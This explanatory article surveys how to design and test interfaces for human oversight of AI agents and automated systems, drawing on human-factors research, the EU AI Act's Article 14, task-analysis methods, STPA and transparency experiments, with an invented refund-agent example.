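# Designing and testing interfaces through which people oversee AI systems and intervene in them

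## What must a person be able to do when overseeing an AI system?

Human oversight of an AI system means following what the system does while it runs and changing its course when it goes wrong. The person who does this, called the operator, may be a trained professional in a control room or an ordinary user with a laptop. Much of the current interest concerns agents, which are AI systems that plan and carry out a series of actions with software tools or machines, such as editing files, sending messages or moving a robot arm. Operators follow and influence a system through a control interface, made up of displays, alerts and controls. Designing these interfaces is part of human-computer interaction, the field that studies how people use computers and tests designs with users. It borrows much from human factors, the older study of how people work with aircraft, power stations and other machinery.

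An intervention is any act by which the operator stops, pauses, corrects, redirects or replaces the system while it is working. A takeover is an intervention in which the operator does the task in the system's place. Interventions come late in the oversight process, and most of the ways oversight can fail occur earlier.

### The operator's work as a sequence

The operator monitors the system, detects a sign of trouble, diagnoses its cause, decides what to do, acts, and checks that the act worked. Suppose a small firm asks an agent to free up space on a shared drive by deleting duplicate files. The agent treats files with the same name as duplicates and starts to delete different contracts that are all named "final.pdf".

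An operator who has turned to other work never sees the deletions, and one who is watching may find nothing odd about them, since she asked for files to be deleted. If she does notice that a contract is gone, she may take it for a single slip and restore that one file while the faulty rule keeps running. If she diagnoses the problem correctly, she still has to decide whether to halt the agent now or let it finish the folder, and then find a control that halts it. A deletion job that the agent has already sent to the storage server may continue after the screen shows the agent as stopped, and she would discover this only at the last step, when she checks the result.

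If the operator had an independent 90% chance of getting each of the six steps right, she would complete the whole sequence about 53% of the time (0.9⁶). To complete it 90% of the time, she would need to succeed at each step more than 98% of the time. This is only a rough guide, because real steps are rarely independent (a tired operator does worse at all of them). But it explains why a better stop button may not help much if the operator seldom notices when to press it.

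The early steps should produce situation awareness. The standard account, by the human factors researcher Mica Endsley, has three levels: perceiving the relevant elements of a situation, understanding what they mean, and projecting what will happen next. In the example, the operator perceives the file names in the list, understands that files with the same name hold different contracts, and projects that the agent will soon reach the folder of signed originals. Projection lets her act before the damage is done. *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (Endsley, 1995) identified attention and working memory as critical limits on situation awareness, so showing everything on a screen does not by itself make the operator aware of it.

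Some researchers find the concept of operator awareness circular because investigators infer from an operator's mistake that she lost awareness, then use that loss to explain the mistake. This is a reasonable objection to accident reports written in hindsight, but it is weaker when researchers measure awareness separately from performance, for instance by questioning operators in the middle of a task.

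### Supervisory control and levels of automation

Engineers called this kind of work supervisory control long before AI agents existed. In supervisory control, a person directs a machine through a computer without steering every movement. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) examined it for remotely operated underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), a workshop report for the US National Research Council, defined it in a strict and a broad sense. In the strict sense, one or more operators set the initial conditions for a computer, adjust it occasionally and receive information from it, while the computer closes a control loop through sensors and effectors. This means the computer measures the results of its own actions and corrects them without waiting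 for a person, as a thermostat does. In the broad sense, the computer need only turn raw data into an integrated display, or a short command into detailed actions, even with no immediate feedback.

A coding agent that writes a program, runs the tests, reads the errors and tries again fits the strict definition, while a tool that converts a typed question into one database query fits only the broad one. The difference matters to the operator because a system that fits the strict definition can stray far from the original instruction before she looks again.

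Sheridan and Hennessy describe the supervisor's behaviour as a cycle of planning, instructing the computer, monitoring it, intervening when necessary, and learning from the experience to plan better. The supervisor makes small adjustments at very short intervals while monitoring, gives new instructions at longer intervals after intervening, and applies lessons to planning at the longest intervals. In their simplest case, a lift attendant sees a passenger approaching and presses a button to reopen the closing doors, which requires no model of the machinery. But the supervisor of a complex system cannot follow every event, and may be unable to weigh all the relevant factors even with full information. Sheridan and Hennessy concluded that the interface should ideally present exactly the information a decision requires in the most understandable form, draw attention to conditions such as failures,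 and suggest courses of action or show their likely results.

A computer can do more or less of a task alone. Sheridan and Verplank's scale of ten levels of automation is still the common point of reference, and a condensed version follows.

| Level | What the computer does | What remains for the person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | Every decision and action |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | Choosing and acting |
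| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Choosing and acting |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Accepting it or not, and acting |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion after approval | Approving or refusing |
| 6 | Carries it out unless vetoed within a set time | Vetoing in time |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Correcting afterwards |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person on request | Asking, then correcting |
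| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its program so determines | Correcting what comes to light |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person | Nothing |

The line between levels 5 and 6 separates two roles that discussions of AI oversight often confuse. At level 5 the person is in the loop, which means the process waits for her approval. From level 6 to level 9 she is on the loop, which means the process continues without her but she can correct it from outside. In practice, if she does nothing, the work stops at level 5 but continues at levels 6 to 9. Being in the loop does not guarantee oversight, though, because an operator can approve a request without reading it.

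A single scale of automation can't show that a system automates some parts of a task more than others. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits the work into four stages (acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out) and lets the level vary between them. An email agent could then sort and summarise messages by itself while sending stays at level 5. The paper starts from the premise that automation changes people's work rather than just reducing it. Designers should therefore judge a proposed level first by its effects on the operator's workload, situation awareness, complacency and skill, and then by factors such as reliability and the consequences of a wrong action.

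Researchers dispute whether such models predict behaviour outside the laboratory. In a reply to a paper by David Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agreed with him that models built on human information processing may describe operators of complex systems poorly, and that research should move towards the problems of real operating environments. The levels are thus best used as a vocabulary for describing who does what, since a designer cannot use them to predict how well a given operator will cope.

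### Why watching is harder than doing

Giving operators less to do can make them worse at what remains. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a short paper mainly about process plants with some examples from cockpits, explains why. A designer who thinks operators are unreliable automates whatever can be automated, which leaves people with an arbitrary collection of tasks that nobody knew how to automate. Two of these tasks are watching for failures and taking over when one occurs, and automation undermines people's ability to do either.

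Skill is the first thing operators lose when they stop practicing. An experienced plant operator moves a process to a new setting with few actions, and the output settles smoothly, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. A former expert who has spent months watching may perform like a beginner. The operator also takes over when something is already wrong and the situation calls for more skill than usual. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of the time relied on the experience of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have. Her final irony is that the most successful systems, those that rarely need a person, may need the greatest investment in training.

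People who only watch a process also become less aware of what it is doing, and the two losses together make up the out-of-the-loop problem. People who control a process by hand keep a running picture of it in their heads, built from their own recent predictions and decisions. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to build this picture. Someone who has only been watching and must suddenly act has minimal information to go on. In a 2005 air traffic control simulation, experienced controllers worked with a device that flagged conflicts between aircraft several minutes ahead. When the device failed near the end, considerably fewer controllers spotted the conflict than when they handled the traffic manually.

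Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens, so asking operators to watch more carefully is not enough. An alarm can monitor the display instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log does not help much, since people can write down numbers without taking them in. And if a computer is used because it decides faster and considers more factors than a person can, the operator cannot check its decisions in real time. She can judge only whether they look acceptable, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task" where human judgement was already inadequate.

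Automation can also hide a failure by compensating for it until it no longer can. Bainbridge described this problem and advised that automatic systems "should fail obviously". Two years later, a China Airlines jet lost power in one engine, and the autopilot corrected for the imbalance by lowering the left wing, so the crew did not see the problem build up. Once the autopilot was off, the aircraft rolled to the right and descended steeply, which caused extensive damage.

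Later reviews support Bainbridge's argument. Baxter, Rooksby, Wang and colleagues (2012), in *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, found that technology had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained. Strauch (2017) concluded in *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years* that they were still unresolved. A more recent commentary, *AI and the ironies of automation*, applies Bainbridge's points to office work in which agents do the job and a person monitors them. The points fit this work well but not exactly. An agent's operator often has a large amount of text to read, whereas the plant operator watched a dial that rarely changed, so the half-hour limit may not apply unchanged. The point about speed applies more easily. Bainbridge held that if operators must monitor a computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to make them by methods,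 and at a rate, that people can follow.

### Confusion and misplaced reliance

An attentive operator can still be wrong about what the system is doing. Many systems have modes, in which the same command or the same screen with no alerts means different things. Mode confusion arises when the operator believes the system is in one mode while it is in another, so her actions make sense for the mode she has in mind but have a different effect. In 1983 a Korean Air Lines 747 drifted far off course into Soviet airspace, where a fighter shot it down. The most likely explanation is that the crew thought the autopilot was following the route stored in the navigation system when it was holding a fixed compass heading. They did not check their progress by hand. A user could make the same mistake on a smaller scale with a coding agent that has one mode for drafting plans and another for executing them,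 if she types "looks good" to endorse a draft and the agent starts changing files.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's output and give too little weight to contrary evidence, even when that evidence is in front of the operator. Psychologists trace it to a preference for the least effortful way of deciding, a belief that the machine analyses better than they do, and a habit of easing off when sharing work with a person or machine. It produces errors of omission, in which the operator misses a problem because the system gives no warning, and errors of commission, in which she follows a wrong instruction. In one simulator experiment, every pilot who received a false automated alert to shut down an engine did so, although the same pilots insisted in interviews that they would never shut down an engine on such an alert and would only reduce its power to idle.

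General distrust is not the remedy. Sheridan and Hennessy observed that operators act on how trustworthy a system seems to them, and that it can seem more or less trustworthy than it is. They cite a finding that relative novices may hand a task to a computer even when readily available evidence shows that they would do it better and faster themselves. Bainbridge reports the reverse, from a study in which computer assistance made overall performance worse. The operators still made the decisions themselves, and checking the computer only added to their work.

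Appropriate reliance means accepting the system's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. This requires more than knowing how accurate the system is on average. An operator who knows that an agent is right 95% of the time and therefore approves everything will also be right 95% of the time, but she will catch none of its errors. She needs a way to tell correct outputs from incorrect ones that takes less effort than doing the task herself.

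### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act makes much of this a legal duty for "high-risk" systems, which include AI for recruitment, credit scoring and border control, as well as safety components of certain regulated products. An ordinary coding or shopping agent would generally fall outside this category. According to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design high-risk systems, "including with appropriate human-machine interface tools", so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, both in intended use and under reasonably foreseeable misuse. Oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider may build them into the system, specify them for the deployer (the organisation that uses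 it) to put in place, or both.

Paragraph 4 lists what the system must enable overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor its operation, so as to detect and address anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of the possible tendency to rely too much on its output, which the Act names as automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly, with the help of whatever interpretation tools are available;
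- decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or interrupt it through a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The list follows the operator's sequence closely, from monitoring through diagnosis and decision to action. It has no separate entry for the last step, checking that the intervention worked, although the duty to enable monitoring could cover it. The words "in a safe state" matter because, as Bainbridge had already pointed out, some processes, such as an aircraft in flight, need stabilising and cannot simply be shut down. An agent halted halfway through moving a database poses a similar problem.

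The entry on automation bias looks weakest against the evidence, because it requires only that overseers be able to remain aware of the tendency, and the pilots in the simulator erred even though they could state the right response. The article also sets no figure for how many errors an overseer should catch or how quickly she should be able to intervene, so a provider has to work out what "effectively" means for a given system. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

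Article 14 has an additional requirement for remote biometric identification, which includes matching faces at a distance. The deployer may not act or make a decision based on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. This requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is considered disproportionate under EU or national law.

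None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus" amendment of July 2026, postponed them, citing delays in the technical standards that providers need and in the national bodies that will assess compliance. Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products under the safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices and lifts. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same two dates. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are covered only if their design later changes significantly. However, providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design does not change.

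## How do designers find out what the operator needs?

Every operator has to monitor, diagnose, decide, act and check, but what she must notice and how she can respond depend on the job. Designers work this out with task and work analysis, a family of methods that human factors researchers developed for training, control rooms and cockpits. The methods start from different material and produce different kinds of requirements. In an invented example that illustrates these differences, an online clothes shop has an agent that reads customers' complaints, looks up their orders, decides whether to give refunds and sends the money. An employee who used to handle refunds herself now oversees the agent.

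### From the job to the information

Hierarchical task analysis breaks a job into goals, steps and rules for ordering the steps. Stanton (2006), in *Hierarchical task analysis*, traces the method to efforts to work out what trainees needed to learn, and lists interface design and error prediction among its later uses. The analyst first reads manuals, watches people work and interviews them. According to a *Hierarchical Task Analysis flowchart* from a 2013 handbook by Stanton, Salmon and Rafferty, the analyst then states the overall goal, lists the steps that achieve it, and writes a plan for when to do each one. After checking that this description is adequate, the analyst decides whether to break each step down further.

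In the shop, the overall goal is to settle a refund request. The operations are to find the order, establish what went wrong, decide what the shop owes, pay it, and tell the customer. The plan is to do the first three in order, pay only if the shop owes something, and reply either way. "Establish what went wrong" needs to be broken down further, into reading the complaint, checking the courier's record, and checking whether the warehouse has the returned item, while "tell the customer" does not. The analysis shows the designer where the agent could make a mistake, but not what to put on the screen. *Hierarchical Task Analysis*, a guide from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, lists as drawbacks that the method is mainly descriptive, typically does not lead directly to a design, and can take a lot of time for a large task.

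Much of what an experienced clerk knows never appears in a task tree. Cognitive task analysis tries to capture it, often through interviews about critical incidents. The psychologist Gary Klein and colleagues developed one such method, the Critical Decision Method, with fire commanders. According to Klein's website, the interviewer picks a real, unusual incident and goes over it with the expert several times, asking how she assessed the situation and why she decided as she did. Klein and MacGregor (1988) argue in *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making* that expertise often shows only in non-routine cases, because many trained people can handle the routine ones. They also found that rank and years of service don't reliably identify the experts. The interviews produce a list of the cues the expert relied on, a record of how her view of the situation developed, and an analysis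 of each decision point.

Suppose the shop's clerk recalls a customer who said a coat had never arrived, although the courier had recorded it as delivered. Under the written policy, the clerk should have refused a refund. She gave one because the door in the courier's photograph was a different colour from the door in photographs of the customer's earlier deliveries. This cue isn't in any manual, and a designer who had not interviewed her might have shown only the word "delivered".

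*Towards a criteria-based approach to selecting human-AI interaction mode* (2024) used a version of such interviews called applied cognitive task analysis to judge how people and AI should share particular tasks. The method gave good detail on uncertainty, situation awareness and unwritten knowledge. But it focuses on mentally demanding decisions, so it may miss easier work. The questions also did not specifically target risks, although the interviews still produced enough information about them.

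Goal-directed task analysis turns this material into requirements for a display. The analyst identifies the operator's goals and sub-goals, the decisions each goal involves, and the information each decision requires at Endsley's three levels of situation awareness. *A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction* (2025) sets out the procedure for people who supervise groups of robots. Its framework sorts the requirements by type of knowledge to organise the interface, and uses the three levels to design the awareness measures for the user study.

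One of the shop overseer's goals is that the shop pays only what it owes, which involves at least two decisions. To decide whether a payment should go ahead, she has to perceive the complaint, the amount and the delivery photograph, understand whether they support the claim, and project when the money will leave the account. To decide whether the agent is repeating a mistake, she needs refunds grouped by the agent's stated reason and compared with a normal week, so that she can see a faulty rule and estimate what it will cost by evening. A screen that shows one case at a time would give her the information she needs for the first decision but not the second.

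### From the information to the controls

An overseer who knows that a payment is wrong also needs a way to hold it. Interdependence analysis identifies both the information and the controls an operator needs by examining how each party relies on the other. It is part of coactive design, a method that Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues developed for people working with robots (*Coactive Design*, 2014). The analyst fills in a table. The left-hand columns contain a task hierarchy and the capacities each step requires, such as sensing or deciding. Further columns list alternative ways of dividing the work, with one party performing the step and the others supporting it.

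The analyst then colours the cells. For the performer, green means able to do the step, yellow means able but not fully reliable, orange means partly able, and red means unable. For a supporter, green means its help would make the work more efficient, yellow means its help would make the work more reliable, orange means its help is required, and red means it cannot help. Where the performer is weak and a supporter can help, the designer can choose to support that relationship. The designer then derives requirements for what each party must be able to see of the other's state (observability), what each must be able to expect of the other (predictability), and how each can change what the other does (directability).

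In the shop's table, the agent is marked yellow for judging whether a photograph shows the right door, and the overseer is marked yellow as a supporter. She therefore needs to see the photograph and earlier ones from the same address. She must also be able to rely on the agent to hold the payment and ask her whenever it is unsure, and her answer must determine whether the payment is sent.

Johnson and colleagues used the method in a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, in which operators guided a simulated humanoid robot. One task was to pick up a hose. The team first automated the grasp by replaying a recorded script, but the script failed repeatedly. The robot could not verify its grasp, and the script gave the operator no chance to do so. The team then played the script step by step with a preview, but any failure meant starting again with a new script. The final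 version let the operator change, repeat or skip steps. Over five runs the team used 50 scripts, half of them without intervention. Eight of the 50 failed, and the operator recovered each time.

Controls that operators rarely touch can still be essential. The team's operator gave 99% of arm commands through a simple graphical handle, but three of the five runs would have failed without the old joint-by-joint control used for the other 1%. The team won with 52 points to the runner-up's 39. One win cannot show how much was due to the method and how much to the skill of the people using it, and Johnson and colleagues accept that a creative designer could have invented the same features without it. Roboticists still use the method. *Authoring and Operating Humanoid Behaviors On the Fly using Coactive Design Principles* (2023) applies the analysis to a humanoid robot opening a door, and *A System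 for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes a supervision interface based on coactive design.

### Failures that nobody foresaw

So far the analysis has covered the refund job as people know it. Suppose an impatient customer asks the agent for a refund and also disputes the charge with her bank. The bank takes the money back from the shop and returns it to her. The agent finds a valid claim with no refund on record, and pays her too. The agent followed the shop's policy and the bank followed its own, but the customer was refunded twice. The task tree has no step for this because the shop's accountant always handled bank disputes, and the clerk could not describe an incident she had never seen.

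Cognitive work analysis starts from the workplace instead of the task. *Designing Smarter Conversational Agents for Kids* (2025), which applies the method to children's use of voice assistants and similar systems, lists its five parts: the work domain, the control tasks, the strategies people can use, the organisation of the work, and the skills of the people doing it. Work domain analysis uses documents and expert knowledge about a system's purpose and components to produce an abstraction hierarchy. This hierarchy describes the system at five levels, where each level gives the reason for the one below and the means of achieving the one above.

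The top level of the shop's hierarchy is its purpose, to sell clothes at a profit and treat customers fairly. The second level holds the values and balances the shop must maintain, including the rule that a customer gets back no more than she paid. The third holds general functions such as settling claims and receiving returns, the fourth holds what the payment service and warehouse scanner can do, and the fifth holds the particular accounts, parcels and records. The refund rule applies whichever agent or bank is involved. If the interface uses the shop's bank account records, not the agent's own log, to show the total returned for each order, the overseer can see a double payment whatever caused it. Ecological interface design, a way of building displays from this hierarchy, puts such balances directly on the screen.

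Designers can look for the causes of accidents with System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a form of hazard analysis that treats safety as a matter of control. It covers accidents in which no component fails. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander. Engineers knew that its landing legs would produce false signals when they unfolded, but nobody had included this in the software's requirements. The software registered the signals as a touchdown and shut the engines down 40 metres above the surface.

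The method has four steps:

1. Identify the losses to prevent, the hazards (states of the system that could lead to them) and the constraints that rule the hazards out. For the shop, one hazard is that a customer gets back more than she paid.
2. Draw the control structure, showing who can give commands to what and what feedback comes back. The overseer directs the agent, which directs the payment service. The bank can also move the shop's money, and no arrow connects it to the agent.
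3. Ask of each command whether it could cause a hazard if someone fails to give it, gives it, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or applies it for too long or too short a time. One answer is that the agent pays a refund while the bank is returning the money for the same order.
4. Work out how this could come about. Here the agent receives no news of disputes, so its record of the order is wrong.

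Researchers have begun to use STPA on advanced AI. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) asked the same four questions about each control action it examined and typically found several unsafe versions of each. Leveson and Thomas report that in comparisons STPA found every scenario that older methods found, and many more. Leveson created the method, so independent comparisons would carry more weight. STPA's results also depend on the diagram. An analyst who leaves out the bank will miss the double payment. The balance on the screen would still reveal it, but only after the money had gone.

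The requirements for the shop's interface now look like this:

| Operator's decision | Information | Control | Main source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should this payment go ahead? | Complaint, amount, delivery photographs, time the money leaves | Hold, release or change the amount | Clerk interview, goal-directed task analysis |
| Is the agent repeating a mistake? | Refunds by reason, compared with a normal week | Pause all payments, correct the rule | Goal-directed task analysis |
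| Is this the right door? | Notice that the agent is waiting, photographs from the same address | An answer that decides the payment | Interdependence analysis |
| Has the customer already had her money back? | All money returned for the order, open bank disputes | Block further payments on the order | Work domain analysis, STPA |

### What fieldwork adds

These analyses establish what an operator would need to do the job well, but not how people behave once they have an agent to oversee. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 software developers for about an hour each in July and August 2025. All used coding agents at least weekly for professional work, and 12 used them daily. The researchers let the developers explain what oversight meant to them, then coded the transcripts for recurring practices and problems. They found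 four forms of oversight work, two of which begin before the agent starts on the task.

The first, a priori control, means setting limits and standing instructions, such as a list of files the agent may never delete. Some developers put a lot of time into this while others kept the default settings, and several felt they had little real control over how the agent worked. In co-planning, developers draft a plan with the agent and split the task into small pieces that they can test separately. They struggled to judge how much detail to give the agent and to put their intentions into words.

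Real-time monitoring was rare, and most participants never deliberately read the agent's reasoning as it worked. They noticed indirect signs, such as an unusually long run. Some found redirecting an agent mid-task unreliable, and one preferred to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again. Participants talked most about post hoc review, which means checking finished work. One developer read and approved every line of code meant for a larger system, while others let agents run freely on prototypes. Reviewing was slow because they had not written the code themselves, and each correction could cause changes elsewhere that they also had to review.

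To cope, the developers took four shortcuts when reviewing the agent's finished work. They treated its plan as a faithful account of what it had done, took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, skimmed outputs and summaries for anything odd, and trusted the agent where they lacked the knowledge to judge it. One had shipped a feature in a programming language he had not known a month earlier, after reviewing lines that "looked legit". Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations to systems that produce too much to check. They may be right, but we cannot tell from interviews how many errors the shortcuts let through, and the last one fails when operators most need help, because they cannot recognize the agent's mistakes themselves.

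The study is also limited because twelve of the 17 interviewees worked at the researchers' own company, and because the interviewers' questions about work before, during and after a run helped shape the four categories. Still, the findings suggest two requirements for the refund agent that are missing from the table. The overseer should be able to see and set the agent's limits, such as the largest refund it may pay on its own, before it handles its first case. After she corrects a rule, the interface should show which decisions have changed, so that she doesn't have to review every decision again.

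Designers can also have future overseers try the work and sketch their own tools. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes four co-design workshops, each with three people who had experience of grading in computer science or psychology. Each workshop had two two-hour sessions. In the first, participants had 20 minutes to oversee an AI system that had marked two exercises with 41 student answers each. They then wrote down their approaches and difficulties and grouped them on a shared chart called an affinity diagram. In the second session, they brainstormed solutions and built a paper mock-up of the interface they wanted.

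Most participants began by grading every answer themselves and comparing marks, although they had less than 15 seconds per answer. They found this inefficient and frustrating. One blamed the layout, which looked like the exams she used to mark and drew her back into old habits. Four requirements came out of the discussions:

- a clear understanding of their role and responsibilities;
- insight into what the AI does well or badly and how it reaches its decisions;
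- a meaningful contribution to the work;
- contact with other overseers and with the AI.

In their mock-ups, all four groups added ways to sort or group the answers so that they could concentrate on the ones that mattered, such as those of students just below the pass mark. Two groups left out accept and reject buttons for individual answers, because these would encourage the overseer to judge every one. Designers working from a task analysis might well have included those buttons, since the operator does have to be able to accept or reject a mark.

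Faas and colleagues combined the results with a psychological model of good work into twelve design considerations, and they point out that some of these conflict. For example, showing the overseer how many answers she has not checked gives her feedback, but may push her back into regrading everything. A human-like AI might satisfy a wish for company but also increase over-reliance. The requirements are what 12 people wanted after a short trial, and nobody tested whether the mock-ups would help them catch more errors.

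### When the job changes faster than the analysis

All these methods depend on the job staying the same long enough for someone to analyse it. A power station may run for decades with the same pumps, but the supplier of the refund agent can replace the underlying model overnight, and the shop's owner can tell the agent in one sentence to start offering vouchers. People also change how they work. One of the developers found that checking every step was too slow and switched to writing detailed specifications in advance, which changed what he needed from the interface. A large task hierarchy may be out of date by the time a designer finishes it.

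One reply is to keep revising the analysis. Johnson and colleagues include a step called evaluation of change because every new mechanism can alter what people and machines need from each other. They expect the interdependence table to evolve with the design. In their project, the operator could not see the hose until the team built a video display, which changed the colours in the table. Leveson and Thomas likewise say that STPA can begin with a single controller, command and controlled process, and grow more detailed as the design does. For small or hurried projects, *Towards a criteria-based approach to selecting human-AI interaction mode* suggests that people without human factors training could use its criteria as a simple interview protocol.

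Revising the analysis works only if somebody knows that the system has changed. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), which applies STPA to advanced AI, proposes the constraint that safeguards and oversight must "match or exceed the actual capabilities and autonomy level" of the deployed model at all times. Under this constraint, designers would have reason to repeat the analysis after every update, but someone would first have to measure what the new model can do.

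Designers can also focus more on what changes slowly. When the shop introduces vouchers, the task tree is immediately out of date, but a customer should still get back no more than she paid, and the designer only has to count vouchers in the total. This is the better approach for serious losses, since the purposes and balances of a business usually outlast its procedures. Designers still have to study overseers' cues and habits afresh. For instance, real-time monitoring may have been rare among the 17 developers because they gave their agents small, quick tasks, and Dhanorkar and colleagues call for new research on longer and more complex ones.

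## How should the interface show what the AI is doing?

Once designers know what information the operator needs, they can show the state of the work, such as the amount refunded to each customer, or the system's own plans and reasons. Human factors researchers developed a design approach for each. Interfaces for current agents rely mostly on a trace, which is the agent's own record of its plans, actions, reasons and screenshots.

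### Displays that show the limits of the work

Ecological interface design identifies the constraints that the work must respect and displays them so that the operator can see at a glance whether they are met. Kim Vicente and Jens Rasmussen proposed it in the late 1980s and early 1990s for nuclear plants and similar systems, after research at the Risø National Laboratory in Denmark. The name comes from ecological psychology, which studies how people perceive real surroundings rather than laboratory ones.

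The designer takes the constraints from the abstraction hierarchy. In a water tank, for instance, inflow minus outflow must equal the rate at which the volume increases. A conventional display gives the operator three numbers to compare. An ecological display might draw the inflow as a bar above the tank and the outflow as a bar below it, and join their ends with a line that slopes when the two differ. If the slope shows more water flowing in than out but the level is falling, water is escaping somewhere. The operator can see this even if nobody foresaw a leak or programmed an alarm for it.

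For the refund agent, the designer could draw each order as a bar whose length represents the customer's payment, and fill it with every amount the customer gets back. A double refund would then extend past the end of the bar.

Rasmussen distinguished three ways operators work, and a good ecological display supports all of them. In skill-based behaviour, operators act with little conscious thought, so they should be able to act directly on what they see, for instance by clicking a payment in the bar to hold it. In rule-based behaviour, they recognise a familiar cue and apply a known procedure, so an overpayment should always look the same. In knowledge-based behaviour, they reason from first principles in an unfamiliar situation, so they need to see how the parts of the work fit together, for instance through links from the bar to bank disputes and courier records.

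Vicente's group tested the approach on a simulated plant that heated water and supplied it from two reservoirs. In one study from the 1990s, six people ran the plant almost daily for six months. Three had an ecological display, and three had a conventional one that showed the equipment and its outputs. Those with the ecological display controlled the plant more consistently and diagnosed faults more accurately. With only three people per display, however, individual differences could explain part of the gap. The approach is also meant to lower workload in unfamiliar situations, since operators no longer have to do the calculations in their heads.

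An ecological display needs constraints that someone can state and measure. Tasks involving money, stock or files have such constraints, but recommending a holiday destination mostly doesn't. Some parts of that task can still be checked, such as whether the hotel has rooms on the right dates and whether the total fits the budget.

### Displays that show plans, reasons and predictions

The refund bar reveals a double payment, but it does not tell the overseer why the agent paid or what it will do next. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, a US Army Research Laboratory report, set out a model of the information a system should give about itself. Its three levels correspond to Endsley's levels of situation awareness:

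- Level 1 is the system's current state, goals, plans and actions. The refund agent is about to pay £80 for a coat.
- Level 2 is its reasoning and the constraints it took into account. The courier's photograph shows the wrong door, and the shop's policy allows refunds for parcels that never arrived.
- Level 3 is its predictions, with their uncertainty. The money will leave at five o'clock, and the agent puts the chance that the claim is genuine at 80%.

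Endsley's levels build on one another, but a designer can show any of them without the others, so researchers can test what each contributes. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) reviews several such tests. In one, participants watched a virtual environment for threats while keeping track of a robot that carried supplies for a squad of soldiers. Each participant used four versions of the robot's display. When the display showed all three levels, participants understood the robot's reasons and predicted its future state better than when it showed only the first two. The effect on understanding was modest, accounting for about 6% of the variation in scores. Adding marks to show the robot's uncertainty brought no further gain, and workload did not differ between the displays.

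Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) tested decisions as well as awareness in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*. Participants directed a group of unmanned vehicles with the help of a planning agent that offered a first and second choice of plan. The first choice was wrong in three of the eight missions in each block, because the agent lacked outside information such as the commander's intent. Participants performed best when the interface showed all three levels, and neither their workload nor their response time increased. In a later replication, participants again performed best with the fullest display, which this time marked uncertainty separately, but they took longer to respond.

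More information can also do harm. In another experiment in the 2018 review, participants guided a convoy while a software assistant recommended changes of route. Some saw only the recommendation, some also saw a reason ("Dense Fog ahead"), and some saw the reason with the age of the report ("1 hour"). The reason alone made participants less complacent and improved their choices without adding to their workload. Participants who also saw the report's age did about as badly as those who saw no reason. The age was ambiguous because an hour-old report of fog may or may not still be true. In a second experiment, participants also had information about the alternative route, and the reasons no longer helped overall.

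### Better at accepting, no better at rejecting

An average accuracy score combines two abilities: accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) measured them separately. 131 students each made 200 choices between two unmanned vehicles. They had up to 25 seconds per choice and a decision aid that was right 75% of the time. For half the choices, they saw a fuller display with bar graphs showing how the aid had calculated each vehicle's score. For example, if the aid had left out the effect of rain on fuel consumption, the rain symbol was missing from the graph.

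With the fuller display, participants accepted correct advice more often, decided faster and reported lower workload. They did not reject wrong advice more often, even though the screen showed evidence of the aid's mistake, and they became more inclined to agree with the aid generally. The researchers also told half the participants, on each trial, whether the aid was "highly" (90%) or "somewhat" (60%) confident. When the aid was less confident, participants rejected more of its wrong advice but also more of its correct advice, so the labels brought no overall gain. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, likewise found no benefit from confidence estimates in a simulated task of steering ships clear of each other.

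One possible remedy is to give operators the analysis without the recommendation, so that they have to reach their own conclusion. *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 142 students on a similar vehicle task. Without recommendations, participants were slightly better at telling whether the displayed analysis was accurate (94% against 93%), which suggests that they examined it a little more closely. But they chose the right vehicle less often (85% against 89%). The additional analysis improved their choices only when a recommendation came with it.

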